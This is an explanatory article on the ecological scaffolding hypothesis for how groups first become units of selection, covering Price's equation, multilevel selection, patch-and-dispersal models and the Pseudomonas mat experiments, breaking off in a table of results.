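# Ecological scaffolding and externally imposed selection on groups, from cells to AI collectives

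## What is selection on groups, and why does its origin need explaining?

Ecological scaffolding is a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that groups first become able to evolve as groups because of the structure of their environment. When food lies in separate patches, groups of cells stay apart, and a tide or a splash of rain can start new groups by carrying a few cells to fresh patches. These groups differ, multiply and resemble the groups they came from, even though their cells have not evolved any trait for living together. The biologist Paul Rainey and his collaborators developed the hypothesis to explain the origin of multicellular life. Related questions arise wherever something outside a group determines which groups persist, as when a breeder picks whole cages of hens, customers abandon a firm, or a company keeps one team of AI agents and deletes another.

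In this literature, a *particle* is the lower-level unit, such as a cell, a hen or a software agent, and a *collective* is the group it belongs to. The terms are relative, so a yeast cell is a particle in a clump of yeast and also a collective of the genes inside it. An *ecological scaffold* is structure in the environment that gives collectives variation, reproduction and heredity they could not produce themselves. AI engineers use "scaffold" in an unrelated sense, for the software around an AI model: its prompts, tools and memory, and the rules that route work between models. Calling that software an "agent framework" avoids confusion with the biological sense.

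### Lewontin's conditions

Charles Darwin's argument concerned organisms, but its logic is more general. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

1. Its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
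3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The list is deliberately short. It does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural or genetic. It does not require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains growing in a surplus of broth undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The list is also not limited to organisms. Lewontin pointed out that if "member" is replaced with "population", the list describes how one population comes to make up more of a species than another.

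In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) identify the feature an entity needs to meet each of these conditions. Variation requires discrete entities, differences in fitness require entities that reproduce, and heritable fitness requires offspring that resemble their parents. Biologists in this field speak of *Darwinian properties* when an entity has all three features, and of *Darwinian-like properties* when a collective has them only because of its environment.

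Dozens of times in the history of life, units that once reproduced independently have become parts of a larger unit that itself evolves by natural selection. Each such event is called an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Bacterial and archaeal cells merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies. The standard example is multicellularity. When a single-celled alga divides, its daughters swim off and divide in turn. In *Volvox*, a multicellular relative, only a few specialised cells produce new colonies.

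Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, argues that selection on groups is needed to explain the organism itself. This is a reply to the geneticist Jerry Coyne, who once asked whether anything in evolution needs such an explanation and answered, "I can't think of any." For billions of years there were only single cells, and the many-celled body, which biologists cite when they say that individual selection is enough, began as a group of cells.

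### Selection at two levels at once

A trait that benefits a group may leave the members who carry it with fewer offspring than the group's other members. Selection within groups then opposes selection between groups. Both can operate in the same generation, as an example with two groups of 100 particles shows. Group A has 80 cooperators and group B has 20, and the rest are defectors. If p is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator leaves 5p offspring and each defector leaves 5p + 1. All particles therefore benefit from cooperative neighbours, but defectors leave one more offspring than cooperators in the same group because they don't help.

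| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators after | 320 of 420 (76.2%) | 20 of 180 (11.1%) | 340 of 600 (56.7%) |
| Mean offspring per particle | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A, where most of the cooperators live, contributes 420 of the 600 offspring.

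George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects. In the form that Michod uses, with the symbols of the example, it reads:

W̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(W × Δp)

Here W is the mean number of offspring per particle in a group, W̄ is the mean for the whole population, and Δ is the change over one generation. Cov is the covariance across groups, and E is the average across groups. If groups are of equal size, the new overall share of cooperators is E(W × p′) / W̄, where p′ is a group's new share, because each group's new share is weighted by the number of offspring it leaves. Substituting p + Δp for p′, subtracting the old overall share, and multiplying by W̄ gives the two terms on the right.

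The covariance is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. Here it is (4.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2) / 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.36. The within-group term is the average of the losses inside the groups, weighted by how many offspring each group leaves, and is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.20, by the mean fitness of 3 gives the rise of 6.7 percentage points. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, scales fitness so that its mean is 1, so the two terms become 0.12 and −0.053.

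The outcome depends on how much the groups differ. If both had started with 50% cooperators, the between-group term would have been zero and cooperators would have fallen to 41.7%. If one group had been all cooperators and the other all defectors, the two types would not have competed within either group, and cooperators would have risen to 83.3%. This is why the number of founders matters. A group that starts from a single cell is uniform until a mutation occurs, and biologists call such a narrow passage between one collective and the next a *bottleneck*. Cooperation that kills the cooperator needs especially sharp separation between cooperators and defectors. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, the two terms of Price's equation balanced at a mean group size of only about 1.5. In larger groups, the loss within groups was greater than the gain between them.

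But a positive between-group term does not prove that group life had any effect. Michod borrows an illustration from the biologist George Williams, in which a herd of deer is divided into groups at random. Some groups will by chance contain faster deer and lose fewer to predators. Group survival then covaries with group speed, although every deer would run just as fast alone. The cooperators are different, because the number of offspring each one has depends on its neighbours. Price's equation does not distinguish between these cases. It is true by definition, and Gardner defends it as a general definition of selection, not a means of prediction. It also takes the groups as given. Nothing in the cooperator example explains why there were two groups or what happens to them afterwards.

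### Counting particles or counting groups

The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two senses of "group selection" in 1988. In multilevel selection 1, or MLS1, a group's fitness is the number of offspring particles its members leave. In multilevel selection 2, or MLS2, it is the number of offspring groups. In the example, group A has an MLS1 fitness of 420 and group B has 180. Their MLS2 fitness depends on whether the offspring form new groups, which the example doesn't specify. If A just grows to 420 members and B to 180, neither has reproduced as a group. If the offspring split off into new groups of 60, A has seven daughter groups and B has three.

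In MLS1, collectives must reappear regularly across generations but need not be one another's parents and offspring, according to the philosopher Samir Okasha, quoted in Asher (2025), *Ronald Fisher and group selection*. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought the dispute over such cases was about terminology, and some others would still call them individual selection in a structured population. MLS2 requires groups to produce offspring groups, as when a beehive sends out a swarm that founds another hive. Many biologists describe a transition in individuality as a change from MLS1 to MLS2.

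For MLS2 to change anything, daughter groups must also resemble their parents. *Group heritability* is the degree to which they do so in the trait under selection. If the daughters of A and B stay separate, A's seven will each have about 76% cooperators and B's three about 11%, so the family difference persists. If all 600 offspring instead mix and settle at random into ten groups of 60, every new group will have roughly 57% cooperators, give or take about six points, whichever group its members came from. Group heritability is then zero, the groups hardly differ, and under the same rules cooperators drop back to about 50% in the next generation, which cancels the gain.

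Lewontin expected group heritability to be low usually. Heritability is highest in units that cannot reshuffle their contents, such as organelles and asexual cells, and lower in populations, whose members come and go. Populations also arise and die out more slowly than their members do, so selection among them has fewer chances to act. Lewontin thought it would work best in colonising species, where each population starts from a few founders and lasts about one generation.

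These doubts belonged to a wider dispute. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals restrain their own numbers because populations that overused their food had died out. Williams replied in 1966 that individual selection explains many supposed group adaptations, that kin selection (the spread of a trait through its benefits to relatives) explains others, and that nobody had good evidence of populations regulating themselves. Lewontin largely agreed but accepted a few real cases. By Asher's account, group selection then stayed unpopular for much of the late twentieth century before opposition softened. Gardner considers the dispute largely settled because kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing the same overall covariance between trait and fitness. Not everyone accepts that the two are equivalent, but both approaches start from groups that already exist.

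### The circularity problem

Suppose a mutation makes daughter cells stick together after they divide. They form a cluster that grows as its cells keep dividing, but nothing yet makes the cluster produce another cluster. *Ecological scaffolding*, a paper from Rainey's laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls such a cluster an evolutionary dead end, like the body tissue of an animal. The usual Darwinian explanation, that clusters which reproduced more reliably left more descendants, cannot account for how clusters began to reproduce. Selection of that sort needs clusters that already reproduce and whose offspring already resemble them.

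Much of the earlier work on transitions focused on a different obstacle, cheats that take the benefits of a group without contributing to them. Bourrat and colleagues accept that cheats matter but argue that cooperation alone does not produce a new individual. This seems right, because selection cannot act between clusters of cells that never produce new clusters, however well the cells cooperate.

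One way out of the circle is *co-option*, in which a trait of single cells takes on a new role in the group. For example, when a mutation stops yeast cells from separating after division, they form branching clusters, and pieces that break off grow into new clusters. A single fault in ordinary cell division thus gives the clusters a crude form of reproduction and, because each piece carries its parent's mutation, some heredity. Bourrat and colleagues accept that such cases need no scaffold, but argue that suitable cell traits may not always be available. This problem is worst at the origin of life, when there were no cells with traits to co-opt.

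The other solution is structure imposed from outside, as with the patches and the tide. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that pores in the mineral deposits of hydrothermal vents could have held early molecules together before cell walls existed. They also point to microbes that live inside hosts. Each host is a bounded patch of resources, and when a few microbes infect a new host, it resembles the birth of a new group.

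Lewontin described a case of this kind in 1970, long before it was called scaffolding. Australia had introduced the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Some years later, virus from the wild had become milder even in laboratory rabbits, which had had no chance to evolve resistance. Lewontin saw no advantage in mildness for a virus competing with others inside the same rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits, a few particles at a time, and they do not bite dead ones. A strain that killed quickly therefore destroyed its own group, the viruses within one rabbit, before that group could found another. The viruses had no mechanism for reproducing as groups. Instead, the rabbits kept the groups separate and the mosquitoes spread them to new hosts. Lewontin predicted that the trend toward mildness would stop if a flea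 could spread the virus from dead rabbits.

Selection imposed from outside can also produce heredity in a group that lacks it, according to a yeast experiment in *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026). The experimenters gave yeast cells two plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves independently. One carried a red fluorescent marker and the other a green one, and the experimenters selected for yellow, which required both markers. Yellow soon disappeared without this selection and persisted with it, but at first yellow cells seldom had yellow offspring. Over 70 cycles of selection they came to do so reliably, because the two plasmids had recombined with a third, native to yeast, into a single loop that copied itself as a unit. The host cells could already divide, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a group without such a host begins to reproduce.

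## How can patches and periodic dispersal make groups evolve?

*Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019; journal version 2020) presents a mathematical model of the patches and tides. The cells in the model have no traits for group life, such as sticking together, sending signals or recognising relatives. In the basic version of the model, only the cells' growth rate can evolve.

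Every patch starts with the same supply of food and a single cell. The cell and its descendants divide, use up the food and die. After a fixed time T, wind, splashing water or a tide carries some of the living cells to fresh patches, one to each, and the cycle begins again. Cells have no other way to reach a new patch, so those that stay behind have no descendants in later cycles.

### Growth and decline in one patch

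Two quantities describe a patch. The share of the original food that remains is y, which starts at 1. The number of living cells, measured on the same scale, is x, so x = 0.1 means 100,000 cells in a patch that began with a million units of food. They change as follows:

dy/dt = −bxy

dx/dt = (by − 1)x

The growth rate b is the number of offspring a cell produces in an average lifetime while food is plentiful. An average lifetime is the unit of time, so cells die at rate 1. Each birth uses one unit of food, which is why the same term, bxy, appears as a loss in the first equation and a gain in the second. (The same equations describe an epidemic in a closed population, with food in the place of uninfected people and cells in the place of infected ones.)

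The population grows as long as by is greater than 1, and peaks when the food has fallen to y = 1/b. To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dx/dy = −1 + 1/(by)

Integrating from the start, where y = 1 and x is close to zero, gives x = 1 − y + (ln y)/b. At y = 1/b this becomes:

peak x = 1 − 1/b − (ln b)/b

The table gives the peak for four growth rates. The other columns come from solving the equations for one founder and a million units of food, the amount Black and colleagues used in their simulations.

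| Growth rate b | Peak x | Time of peak | Living cells at time 10 | Living cells at time 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.045 | about 31 | 55 | 45,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.063 | about 25 | 150 | 28,000 |
| 1.8 | 0.118 | about 17 | 2,900 | 350 |
| 2 | 0.153 | about 14 | 20,000 | 25 |

Fast growers reach a higher peak population because their births outpace deaths by a wider margin, but they also peak earlier and then crash. Cells with a growth rate of 2 eventually eat about 80% of the food, while those with a rate of 1.4 eat only about 51%, so the fast growers have less left to replace the cells that die. In the table, the fastest type has by far the most living cells at time 10 and the fewest at time 30.

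### Why slow growth can win

At time T, each new patch gets one founder cell. That cell comes from a patch chosen at random, with probability proportional to the patch's number of living cells. This is equivalent to drawing founders at random from all the living cells, so a patch with twice as many living cells as another founds, on average, twice as many new patches.

Suppose slow-growing cells, with a growth rate of 1.4, start half the patches and fast-growing cells, with a rate of 1.8, start the other half. If dispersal comes at time 10, the slow growers make up about 2% of living cells and start about 2% of the next patches. If dispersal comes at time 30, they start about 99% of them.

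Yet the slow type loses whenever the two share a patch. Write f for the fast type and s for the slow one. The ratio of their numbers obeys

d/dt ln(x_f / x_s) = (b_f − b_s)y

The right-hand side is positive as long as any food remains. Both types die at the same rate, so the slow type never catches up. If one cell of each type founds a patch together, the fast cell has about 350 living descendants at time 30, while the slow cell has 0.1 on average, so its line has usually died out. The same slow cell would have had 45,000 if it had founded the patch alone. Slow growth is an advantage only when the food a cell leaves uneaten goes to its own descendants, as it does when a patch has a single founder.

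Mutation still produces some competition inside a patch. In the simulations, a mutant daughter's growth rate was one small step above or below its mother's, with equal probability. But most mutants appear only after the founder's line has become large, so they stay rare until the next dispersal. A mutant that happens to found a patch then no longer competes with its faster-growing relatives.

Black and colleagues started every simulation with a growth rate of 1.8, at which the number of cells in a patch peaks at about time 16.5, and capped the rate at 2. They ran the model 50 times with dispersal at time 10 and 50 times with dispersal at time 30, each for 200 generations of patches. Under early dispersal, the growth rate rose to the cap. Under late dispersal, it fell to the rate that maximises the number of cells alive at time 30, about 1.4 by the equations above. Patches became larger at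 dispersal in both cases. The growth rate evolved more slowly under late dispersal because a slow-growing mutant begins as a small minority among faster cells and founds a new patch only by chance.

The *second timescale* on which patches are founded and die out, longer than the generation time of cells, matters more than the particular dispersal times. For any starting growth rate above 1, some dispersal times favour faster growth and later ones favour slower growth. If dispersal coincides with the peak, the rate stays about the same. Black and colleagues prefer to describe the origin of multicellular life in terms of timescales rather than higher and lower levels.

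Under late dispersal, patches seem to become fitter while their cells become less fit because the two kinds of fitness are measured over different periods. Some biologists have described a transition in individuality as a "decoupling" of the two, but Nitschke, Black and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations*, note that cell fitness and patch fitness are always equal if measured over the same events. A slow-growing cell has fewer offspring in the next hour but more descendants after the next dispersal, so it is fitter over the longer period.

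Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, points out that the cells in a patch affect one another through the food they share, so a cell's long-term success depends on its neighbours. This makes the patches different from Williams's herds of deer, in which each deer would have run just as fast alone.

The patches now have all three Darwinian-like properties, and Black and colleagues could even draw family trees of patches. But they stress that the patches are not organisms, that changes in the cells' growth rate explain everything that happens to the patches, and that the Darwinian-like properties would disappear without the patches and the dispersal.

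### Cells that give up reproduction

In most multicellular organisms, some cells never contribute to the next generation. To see whether patches could favour such a division of labour, Black and colleagues added a second type of cell. G cells behave as before, except that each birth has a probability q of producing an S cell instead of another G cell. S cells eat, but they cannot divide or disperse. They stand for the body, or soma, and G cells stand for the germ line. With z for the number of S cells, on the same scale as x, the equations for the cells become:

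dx/dt = b(1 − q)yx − x

dz/dt = bqyx − z

Both q and the growth rate could now mutate. When S cells did nothing useful, q fell to zero whether dispersal was early or late, as expected, because S cells consumed resources and left no descendants.

In the next version of the model, S cells helped G cells to disperse, for example by attracting whatever carries cells away. They multiplied a patch's chance of supplying a founder by 1 + 200z, so 5,000 S cells in a patch with a million units of food doubled that chance. Under late dispersal, q rose from zero and settled near 0.08, but under early dispersal S cells did not spread.

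The difference follows from the equations. With early dispersal at time 10 and the maximum growth rate of 2, a patch without S cells holds about 20,000 G cells. If 8% of births produce S cells, the loss compounds with every round of division, and the patch ends up with about 4,400 G cells and 390 S cells. Those S cells raise its chance of supplying founders by only 8%, far too little to offset the loss of almost four-fifths of its G cells. With late dispersal, rapid growth has no advantage. A lineage can make up for the births that produce S cells with a somewhat higher growth rate, and the simulated populations did so. A patch with 40,000 G cells would then have about 3,500 S cells, which raise its chance of supplying founders by 70%.

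Early dispersal can also favour S cells if the cap on growth is higher, because cells then grow fast enough to exhaust their food before dispersal. Black and colleagues think this is less likely in nature, because real cells are probably already close to their maximum growth rate, and mutations that slow growth arise much more easily than those that speed it up.

This is the model's most interesting result, because a trait that ends a cell's own line is hard to explain by looking at that cell alone. But the modellers built in the existence of S cells and the strong help they provide, and let only their frequency evolve. The simulations therefore show that late dispersal can maintain a sterile helper once mutation has produced one, but not how easily such a mutation arises.

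### How many founders are too many?

A single founder per patch is a strict requirement that a splash of rain will not always meet. Nitschke and colleagues tested how much this requirement matters, using a fully random model in which cells also produce waste that kills them. They used 100 patches and dispersed cells long after the populations had peaked. With one founder per patch, the growth rate fell from 3 to about 1.5.

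With two to five founders, the growth rate still fell, but more slowly. The modellers split each generation's change into a within-patch part and a dispersal part, much as Price's equation does. Extra founders increased the within-patch part because different types competed from the start. They also reduced the dispersal part, because patches with different mixtures of founders ended up at similar sizes, leaving less variation for dispersal to act on. At about 15 founders the two parts almost cancelled. At 20 the direction reversed, and the growth rate rose without limit.

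That threshold depends on the set-up. With 500 patches instead of 100, chance affected dispersal less, and selection between patches stayed strong enough to prevent the reversal.

Bottlenecks also don't have to be narrow every time. Nitschke and colleagues ran a version in which most patches had 20 founders and a few had only one. Single founders in five patches out of 100 were enough to make the growth rate fall again. When a slow-growing cell founds a patch alone, it fills the patch with slow growers. If 20 cells from that patch then found another, nearly all of them are slow growers too, so the effect of one narrow bottleneck lasts through several wide ones.

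This makes scaffolding more plausible as a natural process, but the simulations varied the number of founders without mixing founders from different patches. All the founders of a patch came from the same parent patch, so even 20 of them resembled the parent group. Mixing threatens group heritability more than a larger number of founders does, as the example of 600 offspring settling at random showed, and a real tide would probably cause some mixing. Nitschke and colleagues list the absence of migration among the limits of their model, as well as the simultaneous dispersal of all patches.

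Their model also leaves out early death. Cells do not start to die until waste builds up, so a lone founder is never at risk. They expect that many patches would otherwise die out by chance, especially those with few founders and slow growth, and that this might favour wider bottlenecks, even though single founders prevent competition. The risk can be estimated from the simpler model of 2019, whose equations treat the number of cells as a smooth quantity. If births and deaths instead happened at random at the same rates, a single founder's line would die out with probability 1/b while food was still plentiful, where b is the growth rate. That is 50% for a growth rate of 2 and 71% for a rate of 1.4.

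If occasional bottlenecks are enough, it is puzzling that so many organisms start each generation as a single cell. Nitschke and colleagues suggest that bottleneck size may have evolved too, because narrow bottlenecks speed up adaptation and protect a division of labour. They tried to simulate this by letting cells evolve a "stickiness" that determined how many dispersed together, but could not separate its effects from those of changes in patch size.

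### Haystacks, hosts and droplets

In 1964, Maynard Smith imagined a similar population structure in mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds each colony, her descendants breed in the haystack for several generations, and then all the mice scatter, mate and colonise new haystacks. Timid mice die out in any haystack they share with aggressive ones, but haystacks with only timid mice send out more colonists. Timidity can therefore spread, though Maynard Smith, who was sceptical of group selection, thought the necessary conditions would seldom hold.

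The haystacks are patches, the female is a bottleneck and the scattering is periodic dispersal. The main difference is that Maynard Smith assumed timid colonies were more productive. In the patch model, slow growth is an advantage because of how food is consumed, and it becomes a disadvantage if dispersal comes early. Another difference is that Maynard Smith was asking how altruism could spread among animals that were already organisms.

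Models of disease are a closer match, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, because pathogens such as the myxoma virus depend on transmission between hosts just as cells in the patch model depend on dispersal. The comparison has limits because many pathogens, as Nitschke and colleagues note, spread before their numbers in the host peak. In the patch model, such early dispersal favours fast growth and usually does not select for division of labour.

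Black and colleagues predict from the same comparison that pathogens which pass through narrow bottlenecks should have more complex life cycles than biologists have recognised, possibly including a division of labour. HIV often starts a new infection from one or very few virus particles, and some virologists suspect that it keeps slowly evolving lineages in reserve, like a germ line. In *Salmonella*, some cells provoke inflammation in the gut, which benefits faster-growing cells that do not provoke it. The host's defences kill the provoking cells, so they are a dead end, like S cells. Both examples fit the prediction, but other researchers had described them before the model existed, so they are not tests of it.

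A laboratory version of temporary patches also came before the model. In *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (2016), Matsumura and colleagues studied RNA molecules that an enzyme copies. Some could catalyse a reaction. Others were parasites, shorter molecules that the enzyme copied faster, and they took over in an undivided solution. The catalytic RNA survived when the experimenters repeatedly divided the solution into tiny droplets, kept the droplets that showed catalytic activity, and pooled their contents.

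The droplets had no machinery for dividing, and a new droplet could receive molecules from many old ones, so it had no single parent. Selection on temporary groups can evidently preserve a useful trait without any lineage of groups. In the patch model, cells also go through a common pool, but each patch has one founder and therefore one parent patch. Narrowing the bottleneck to a single cell is thus enough to let a biologist describe a case of MLS1 as MLS2 as well.

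### Is scaffolding old theory under a new name?

The proposal resembles many existing theories, so it is fair to ask what it adds. A kin selectionist can describe the whole model with Hamilton's rule, under which a costly behaviour spreads if rB > C, where C is the cost to the individual, B is the benefit to others and r is the relatedness between them. Cells in a patch with one founder are almost identical genetically, so r is close to 1. Slow growth is then restraint that benefits relatives, and an S cell is an altruist that helps its near-clones, much as a sterile worker bee helps its queen. A multilevel selectionist can instead say that variation is large between patches and small within them, so the between-group term of Price's equation outweighs the within-group term.

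Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) adopt the idea of a scaffold in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, but agree that it overlaps with existing theory. Models of kin selection and multilevel selection both depend on some population structure, and when the environment supplies that structure, it is a scaffold even if the modeller doesn't call it one. They think the concept adds a focus on particular environmental conditions, which older models tend to treat as background, and on how these conditions combine.

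Jones and colleagues simulated altruistic microbes that took up food 2% more slowly than selfish cells but released a substance that lowered the death rate of everyone in the group. When food was fairly plentiful, a single altruist had a 1 in 25,000 chance of taking over a selfish group. With a tenth of the food, groups were so small that chance mattered more than the 2% handicap, and the probability rose to about 1 in 23. But without dispersal, selfish mutants kept displacing the altruists even when food was scarce, and altruists held only 14 of 49 groups in the run they illustrate. When cells moved between groups at random but food was plentiful, altruists always disappeared. When food was scarce and cells moved at random, altruists took over all or nearly all of the population in 28 to 63 of every 100 runs, depending on how and how often cells moved.

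Jones and colleagues attribute this outcome more to chance than to selection. They concede that one could also credit selection, because altruist groups were about six times as large as selfish ones and sent out more migrants. The simulations support their main point, that a model with a fixed food supply would have missed the effect.

Proponents of scaffolding accept much of the criticism. Bourrat and colleagues grant that calculations of relatedness can include the patchiness of resources, and that the most advanced versions of kin selection theory may not need to separate internal causes from external ones. They call scaffolding a shift in perspective, like Richard Dawkins's shift from the organism to the gene, and say that such a shift is not itself a testable hypothesis. They think it is useful because it raises questions about where groups come from. They expect cooperation to follow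 once groups have become units of selection.

In Black and colleagues' model, the cells in a patch are close relatives because the environment lets only one cell into each new patch, and the rest descend from it. Black and colleagues avoid calling slow growers "cooperators" and fast growers "cheats". The labels would fit, but they draw attention to the cell and away from the timing of dispersal, which determines whether slow growth is an advantage.

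The critics seem right that the mechanism is not new. Anyone who knew the haystack model and the theory of virulence could have predicted that late dispersal from single-founder patches would favour restraint. Using this mechanism to escape the circularity problem is newer, since the patches reproduce before any cell has a trait that makes them reproduce. Relatedness can describe that situation, but a calculation that starts with a group of relatives does not explain why the group exists or why it has offspring.

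Whether life ever evolved this way is much harder to establish. Black and colleagues suspect that suitable conditions are rare in nature, which might explain why transitions to multicellular life are rare too. Bourrat and colleagues suggest tidal pools that the sea refills, or reeds in a pond that each support a separate mat of bacteria. But they admit that actual cases are hard to find, because a scaffold is temporary and leaves little trace once organisms no longer need it. This explanation is reasonable, though it makes the historical claim hard to refute. The best evidence so far comes from experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which glass vials took the place of the reeds.

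## What happened when a life cycle was imposed on bacteria?

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* is a bacterium that needs oxygen. In an unshaken vial of broth, the cells soon use up the oxygen in the liquid, and only the surface still has a good supply. Within a few days, mutants appear that overproduce cellulose, which glues daughter cells together after division, and they spread across the surface as a mat. Biologists call these mutants "wrinkly spreaders" because of how their colonies look on an agar plate, where the ancestral type forms smooth colonies. A mat is not buoyant, so its cells must also stick to the edge of the glass (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Evolution of multicellularity*). According to the institute's press release *No lone winners* (2026), ancestral cells reach the surface first and change conditions there in ways that help mat-formers establish themselves.

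Making cellulose uses a cell's resources, but a cell in the mat gains access to oxygen. A mutant that stops making cellulose saves those resources and still gets the oxygen. These mutants, which are smooth again, multiply inside the mat and weaken it until it collapses.

In *Cheats as first propagules*, Rainey and Kerr (2010) argued that the cheats that destroy a mat could also give it a way to reproduce. A mat cannot make another mat, but the cheats are smooth cells that can swim away, and if some of their descendants mutate back to making cellulose, a new mat forms elsewhere. The mat would then be a simple body, with the smooth cells as its germ line.

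Rainey's laboratory imagines this happening in a pond with scattered reeds. A mat forms around each reed, grows too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat then colonise the empty reed. In the experiments, a researcher pipettes the cells from vial to vial.

### Six days as a mat, three days without one

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) imposed such a cycle in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*. It had three steps:

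1. A single mat-forming colony founds a vial. After six days the mat must still be intact, and it must have produced smooth cells.
2. The experimenters shake the vial to break up the mat, spread a diluted sample on agar, and transfer all the smooth colonies together to a fresh vial.
3. Three days later they spread another sample, in which mat-formers must have reappeared. One colony of the most common mat-forming type founds the next cycle.

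A lineage is a series of mats, each descended from the one before. It died out if a mat collapsed early or if the next cell type failed to appear in the sample. At first, each change of type required a new mutation, so lineages often died out. All 120 lineages in a preliminary run had died out by the sixth cycle, mostly because they had not produced enough smooth cells by day six.

For the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues divided 120 lineages into 15 sets of eight. Whenever a lineage died, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same set, which happened about five times per set in each cycle. Lineages could now multiply as well as die, on a timescale of nine days, while their cells divided about once an hour. Every surviving lineage had the same chance of being copied, however many cells it contained, so selection between lineages acted only on survival.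 In the mathematical patch model, by contrast, patches with more living cells had more offspring.

### Was it the life cycle that mattered?

A second treatment used the same vials, schedule and rule for replacing dead lineages. The only difference was that the experimenters picked mat-forming colonies after six days and discarded the smooth ones. New mats were therefore fragments of old ones, and no lineage had to change type. After ten cycles, Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared a representative strain from each set with newly arisen mat-formers.

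| Change after ten cycles | Smooth cells carried forward | Smooth cells discarded |
|---|---|---|
| New mats produced by a lineage | Rose | Rose |
| Cells in a mat after six days | Fell | Rose |
| Tendency of mats to produce smooth cells | Rose | Fell |

When the experimenters discarded smooth cells, better cell growth is enough to explain why lineages became more successful. When they carried smooth cells forward, the cells grew no faster than before, but lineages produced the next cell type earlier and more reliably. The share of mats containing smooth cells peaked on day six, when the experimenters checked for them.

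The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that the life cycle mattered. If mats had become better at producing smooth cells just by adapting to the vials, the same change should have appeared in both treatments. The improvement in lineage success under the full cycle is less certain, because it was only narrowly statistically significant (P = 0.039) and is based on 14 strains.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that lineages became fitter while their cells became less fit, and they interpreted this as a "decoupling" of the two kinds of fitness. Several of them later rejected this interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, by Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022). The experimenters had measured lineages' success over a full cycle but counted cells only within the six-day phase, because following cells through a whole cycle was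 impractical.

The 2022 paper also gives a general proof of the point made by Nitschke and colleagues, that cells and collectives grow at the same rate over the same events. When collectives come in several sizes and the proportion of each size is stable, if the number of collectives grows by a factor of λ in each time step, so does the number in each size class. The total number of cells is the sum of these classes, each multiplied by its cells per collective, so it grows by the same factor. The bacteria had evolved a trade-off in which they filled a mat less well in six days, but their descendants were more likely to survive later cycles.

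In both treatments of the earlier experiment, lineages never mixed. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the effect of mixing in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (2020). In one treatment, each lineage went through the dispersal phase separately. In the other, cells from different lineages competed during that phase, which favoured traits that helped cells grow at the expense of traits that helped groups succeed. The dispersing cells must therefore be kept apart as well as the mats, but in a pond or a tide they would probably mix.

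### A switch made from seven letters

The fittest lineage of the 2014 experiment, line 17, changed type so quickly that Hammerschmidt and colleagues suspected a dedicated mechanism. They sequenced its genome and found that it had gained 53 mutations by the eleventh cycle, far more than expected. A change of one DNA letter in *mutS*, a gene that helps cells correct mistakes in copying DNA, had caused the excess. Without this correction, mistakes are especially common in runs of a single repeated letter, where copying can add or drop a letter.

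One such run, of seven Gs, is in the gene *wspR*. This gene encodes an enzyme that makes a signalling molecule, cyclic-di-GMP, which switches on cellulose production. With seven Gs, the enzyme works and the cell forms mats. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an eighth G shifts every later group of three and disables the enzyme, making the cell smooth. When a later copying error removes the extra G, the cell's descendants form mats again.

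To test this explanation, the experimenters restored the normal *mutS* gene. On a faster, 24-hour schedule, lineages with the defect kept cycling, while all the restored ones died out before completing one cycle. On a 48-hour schedule, some restored lineages survived, but they changed type less reliably and almost never through mutations in the run of Gs.

The switch also depended on line 17's history. Earlier mutations had left the *wspR* enzyme permanently active, and others had blocked other genetic routes to forming a mat. The switch evolved in only one lineage, which then took over all eight places in its set. The experiment shows that selection between lineages can spread such a mechanism, but it provides little evidence about how often one will arise.

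### What happens without the switch?

In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) put line 17 through ten more cycles. They used two versions of the strain, one with the switch intact and one with *mutS* restored, which disabled the switch. Each version grew in standard vials 17 mm wide and in large vials 35 mm wide, where a mat has to span a much larger surface. The four treatments each had 48 lineages in six blocks of eight. The researchers replaced a dead lineage from its own block, and from another block only if all eight had died.

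In the first cycle, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the large vials, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones.

| Switch | Vials | Deaths over ten cycles | New mutations per lineage per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Standard | Few | 13.0 |
| Intact | Large | Many at first, mostly from collapsing mats, then fewer | 12.2 |
| Disabled | Standard | Frequent | 1.0 |
| Disabled | Large | Nearly all lineages at first, then fewer | 29.0 |

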